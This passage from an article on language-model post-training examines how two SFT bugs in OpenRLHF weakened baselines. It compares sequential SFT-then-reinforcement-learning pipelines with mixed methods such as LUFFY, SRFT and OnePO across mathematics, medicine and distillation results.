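The other bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the SFT loss. It averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, when it should have averaged over all tokens in the batch. If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the smaller one counts nine times as much as a token in the larger one. This does no harm in pretraining, because developers pack the text so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. But demonstrations vary in length, so the bug affects almost every step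 of SFT.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests and one general test, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Separate implementation (verl) | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

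The agreement between the repaired program and the separate implementation is strong evidence that the two bugs explain the gap.

In the terms used for two-step estimators, the bug that drops all but the first micro-batch adds variance, while the averaging bug adds bias. If the data are in random order, the first micro-batch is a fair sample of the batch, so dropping the rest makes training noisier but doesn't change what the model should learn. The averaging bug changes the loss itself by giving more weight to tokens in mini-batches with short solutions, and more data would not correct that. In this case, the dropped data did far more damage than the distorted loss.

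The bugs mattered for the comparison because they affected only the SFT baselines. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, while the LUFFY team trained its SFT baseline in OpenRLHF, which does. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. The ReLIFT team used Llama-Factory but didn't release its settings, and the HPT team gave few details of its SFT, so Limozin and colleagues could only assume that the ReLIFT and HPT baselines had the same bugs.

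SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. SFT averaged 48.3 in a new run with those settings, compared with 53.8 with the usual ones. SRFT's lead over SFT alone is 6.2 points in its published figures, but only 2.1 points against the better-tuned baseline.

### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then ran the whole sequence, three passes of SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO, and repeated both stages three times. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, and the other column three tests of science and general knowledge.

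| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT (published) | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT (published) | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT (published) | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY (published) | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY (new run) | 46.3 | 58.0 |
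| ReLIFT (new run) | 48.8 | 56.2 |

In mathematics, the sequential pipeline scores 3.8 points higher than the best mixed method, and the pipeline's average varied by only 0.3 points between runs. Correctly trained SFT scores about as well as the best mixed methods even before any reinforcement learning.

SRFT also scores higher than the sequential pipeline on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so a single run's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. SRFT's advantage on GPQA-Diamond may be partly luck, but there is no evidence that the sequential pipeline is better on these tests.

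The gap is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with little mathematics in its pretraining. On five mathematics tests, SFT alone averaged 33.9 and the full sequence 43.7. The best mixed method, HPT, scored 21.5, and LUFFY scored 14.4. The demonstrations mixed into reinforcement learning were too weak a signal, even though mixing should have its greatest advantage over plain reinforcement learning when a model rarely solves a problem unaided. LUFFY and ReLIFT never earned more than 30% of the possible reward during training, whereas the SFT model started reinforcement learning at about 60%.

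One reason may be that the mixed methods imitated less. SFT made three passes over 46,000 demonstrations, for a total of 138,000 examples. LUFFY processed 64,000, using 128 in each of 500 steps, and grouped each one with seven of the model's own attempts. ReLIFT processed fewer than 9,000, in 138 SFT updates of 64 demonstrations each. The comparison tests the published methods as they stand, so part of the difference may come from the amount of imitation instead of its timing.

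Compute doesn't explain the result. The run with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, at a learning rate five times higher, beat every mixed method in mathematics using about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. SFT takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate eight answers to each problem. However, the full 500 steps bring the total to about 14 × 10¹⁹ by the same formula, more than twice LUFFY's, for a gain of 1.4 points over the short run.

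### How much of a faulty first stage survives?

The bugs also led to an unplanned test of how first-stage errors affect the second stage. Limozin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from both the faulty and the corrected SFT models. The run from the faulty model started with a lower reward and finished with a lower score. Their tables give no final test scores for that run, so it isn't clear how much of the original 5.7-point deficit remained.

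This error could not have passed through a reference policy, because the training had no penalty for moving away from one. It must have passed through the starting weights and the answers they produced. The one-for-one formula for DPO doesn't cover that path, and errors passed on this way can fade as training continues.

In one recent experiment, such errors faded almost completely. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted realistic mistakes, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step, into demonstrations of GSM8K school mathematics problems for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They varied the type and position of the mistake and the share of corrupted examples, producing 361 versions including the clean one. Every version then went through the same reinforcement learning on clean problems. They measured the chance that at least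 one of two answers was correct.

| SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight short additions with wrong answers | – | 69.3% |

The worst corrupted version scored almost zero after SFT, yet finished less than two points behind the version with correct solutions. Across all versions, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with final accuracy. But a near-zero score doesn't always mean that a model has lost the ability to solve problems. In a third of the corrupted versions, the reasoning was correct and only the final answer was wrong, which reinforcement learning can easily correct.

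Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning finds the reasoning. That fits the last row, where eight sums in the right format were enough to nearly double the result of reinforcement learning alone. But another of their results suggests that some effects of SFT last through reinforcement learning. Models trained on full GSM8K solutions finished near 60% whether the solutions were right or wrong, while almost all the models trained on short additions finished higher, by up to nine points. Something about imitating thousands of GSM8K solutions, perhaps their terse style, limited the gains from reinforcement learning even when every solution was correct.

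The two experiments differ most in how much the model had to learn from the demonstrations. The OLMo model could already solve 22% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt before any fine-tuning, so it could learn the rest from the reward alone. Limozin and colleagues used much harder problems, and their SFT stage supplied long reasoning that the base model didn't produce on its own. An error in what the model learns from SFT is easy to undo if the model can learn the same skill from the reward, and likely to persist otherwise. The evidence for this explanation comes from different models, tasks and kinds of error, so an experiment that varied only the difficulty of the problems would test it better.

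### How far the correction reaches

Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, but only once each, and took the scores of the other three methods from the original papers. On Llama, those three had used a simpler prompt. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published figure in mathematics, so their version may have been weaker than the original, or their test conditions stricter. Neither possibility would put the mixed methods ahead, since the sequential pipeline also beat the published scores.

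Limozin and colleagues also started every mixed method from a base model, as each method's inventors had, so they leave open whether mixing might still help after a sound SFT stage.

An earlier study, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence on this question. It tested several methods starting from a Qwen2.5-7B model that SFT had stopped improving. SRFT was unstable from that starting point, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave the best result. The study's sequential pipeline reached 78.1 points, compared with an estimated ceiling of 72.7 for LUFFY.

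That comparison looks lopsided, because SFT used 889,000 demonstrations and the mixed methods used 37,000. Ding and colleagues report that the mixed methods did worse when given the full set. Their results with small datasets are more convincing. SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations reached 74.1, above LUFFY's ceiling. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same demonstrations gave 24.2, compared with 12.2 for HPT and 8.5 for LUFFY. The quantity of data therefore can't fully explain the gap, though the quality of those 1,000 solutions may.

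Ding and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the starting model. HPT did better than the other reinforcement learning methods when training started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but worse than plain GRPO when it started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the original papers used Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) accepts the correction and treats a carefully controlled sequential pipeline as a strong baseline. It also warns, as Kang and colleagues did, that too much SFT leaves less for reinforcement learning to improve.

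*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still relies on a weak baseline. It proposes a mixed method that gives the model a steadily shorter hint and substitutes the expert's full solution whenever the model's continuation is wrong. On the same data and base model, MOER averaged 49.1 in mathematics and its sequential baseline 48.2, while Limozin and colleagues got 52.2 from SFT alone. On the six tests used to measure the bugs, the SFT baseline in *MOER* averages 44.4, almost four points below even the faulty version. Stricter testing probably doesn't explain the gap, because LUFFY scored higher in *MOER* than in the run by Limozin and colleagues. MOER may improve on other mixed methods, but its lead over sequential training depends on a baseline that other researchers have already beaten by nine points.

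### Evidence from other tasks

The best recent case for mixing comes from medicine. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that plain mixing fails for two reasons. Early in training, unfamiliar tokens in a demonstration have too little influence, which is the problem LUFFY's adjustment addresses. Later, the demonstrations hold the model back because it keeps imitating them after it has learned to write better answers.

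Their method, OnePO, restores the full influence of unfamiliar tokens and drops a demonstration once one of the model's own answers scores at least as well. If answers are either right or wrong, OnePO uses a demonstration only when every attempt fails, as HPT does. The two rules differ when answers get graded scores, as they did for half of the medical questions, where a language model checked each response against a list of points to cover.

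With Qwen3-8B-Base and the same 20,000 questions, OnePO scored 67.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 64.5, and reinforcement learning alone 59.8. OnePO also beat the sequential pipeline on multiple-choice medical questions and, with a smaller model, in writing and law. With a different teacher model, keeping every demonstration until the end of training lowered OnePO's HealthBench score from 65.4 to 52.7, well below reinforcement learning alone.

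These results are more convincing than the earlier ones because both approaches learned from the same demonstrations and OnePO won on every medical test. But Chen and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning settings for all methods, and the best settings after SFT may be different, as they were for ORPO. OnePO's lead of 2.7 points is also smaller than the 5.7 points that a mathematics baseline lost because of two unnoticed bugs.

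Mixing may also help a model keep a wider range of solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a method that computes an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update from the same weights at every step and averages them. Among methods with one demonstration per problem, it gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. But it was less accurate on a single attempt than either SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

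The order of training also matters when the expert supplies no written demonstrations. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token, so the student learns from the teacher while keeping its own way of writing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Beats Joint*, compared distillation followed by reinforcement learning with seven ways of combining the two signals. They gave each method the same number of training steps and tuned the weight on the teacher's signal separately for each task. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher had 8 billion.

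| Method | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 49.4 | 28.4 |
| Distillation alone | 53.9 | 31.0 |
| Both, with the best constant rule for each task | 62.8 | 31.6 |
| Both, with the teacher's weight falling gradually | 68.9 | 30.0 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 31.8 |

Training in two separate stages won by almost 12 points on logic puzzles, even against a version that gradually faded out the teacher's signal. In mathematics, it was statistically tied with the three best alternatives. Li and colleagues explain that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those solutions more frequent. When both signals act at once, they say, reinforcement learning concentrates the student's answers before distillation has finished widening them.
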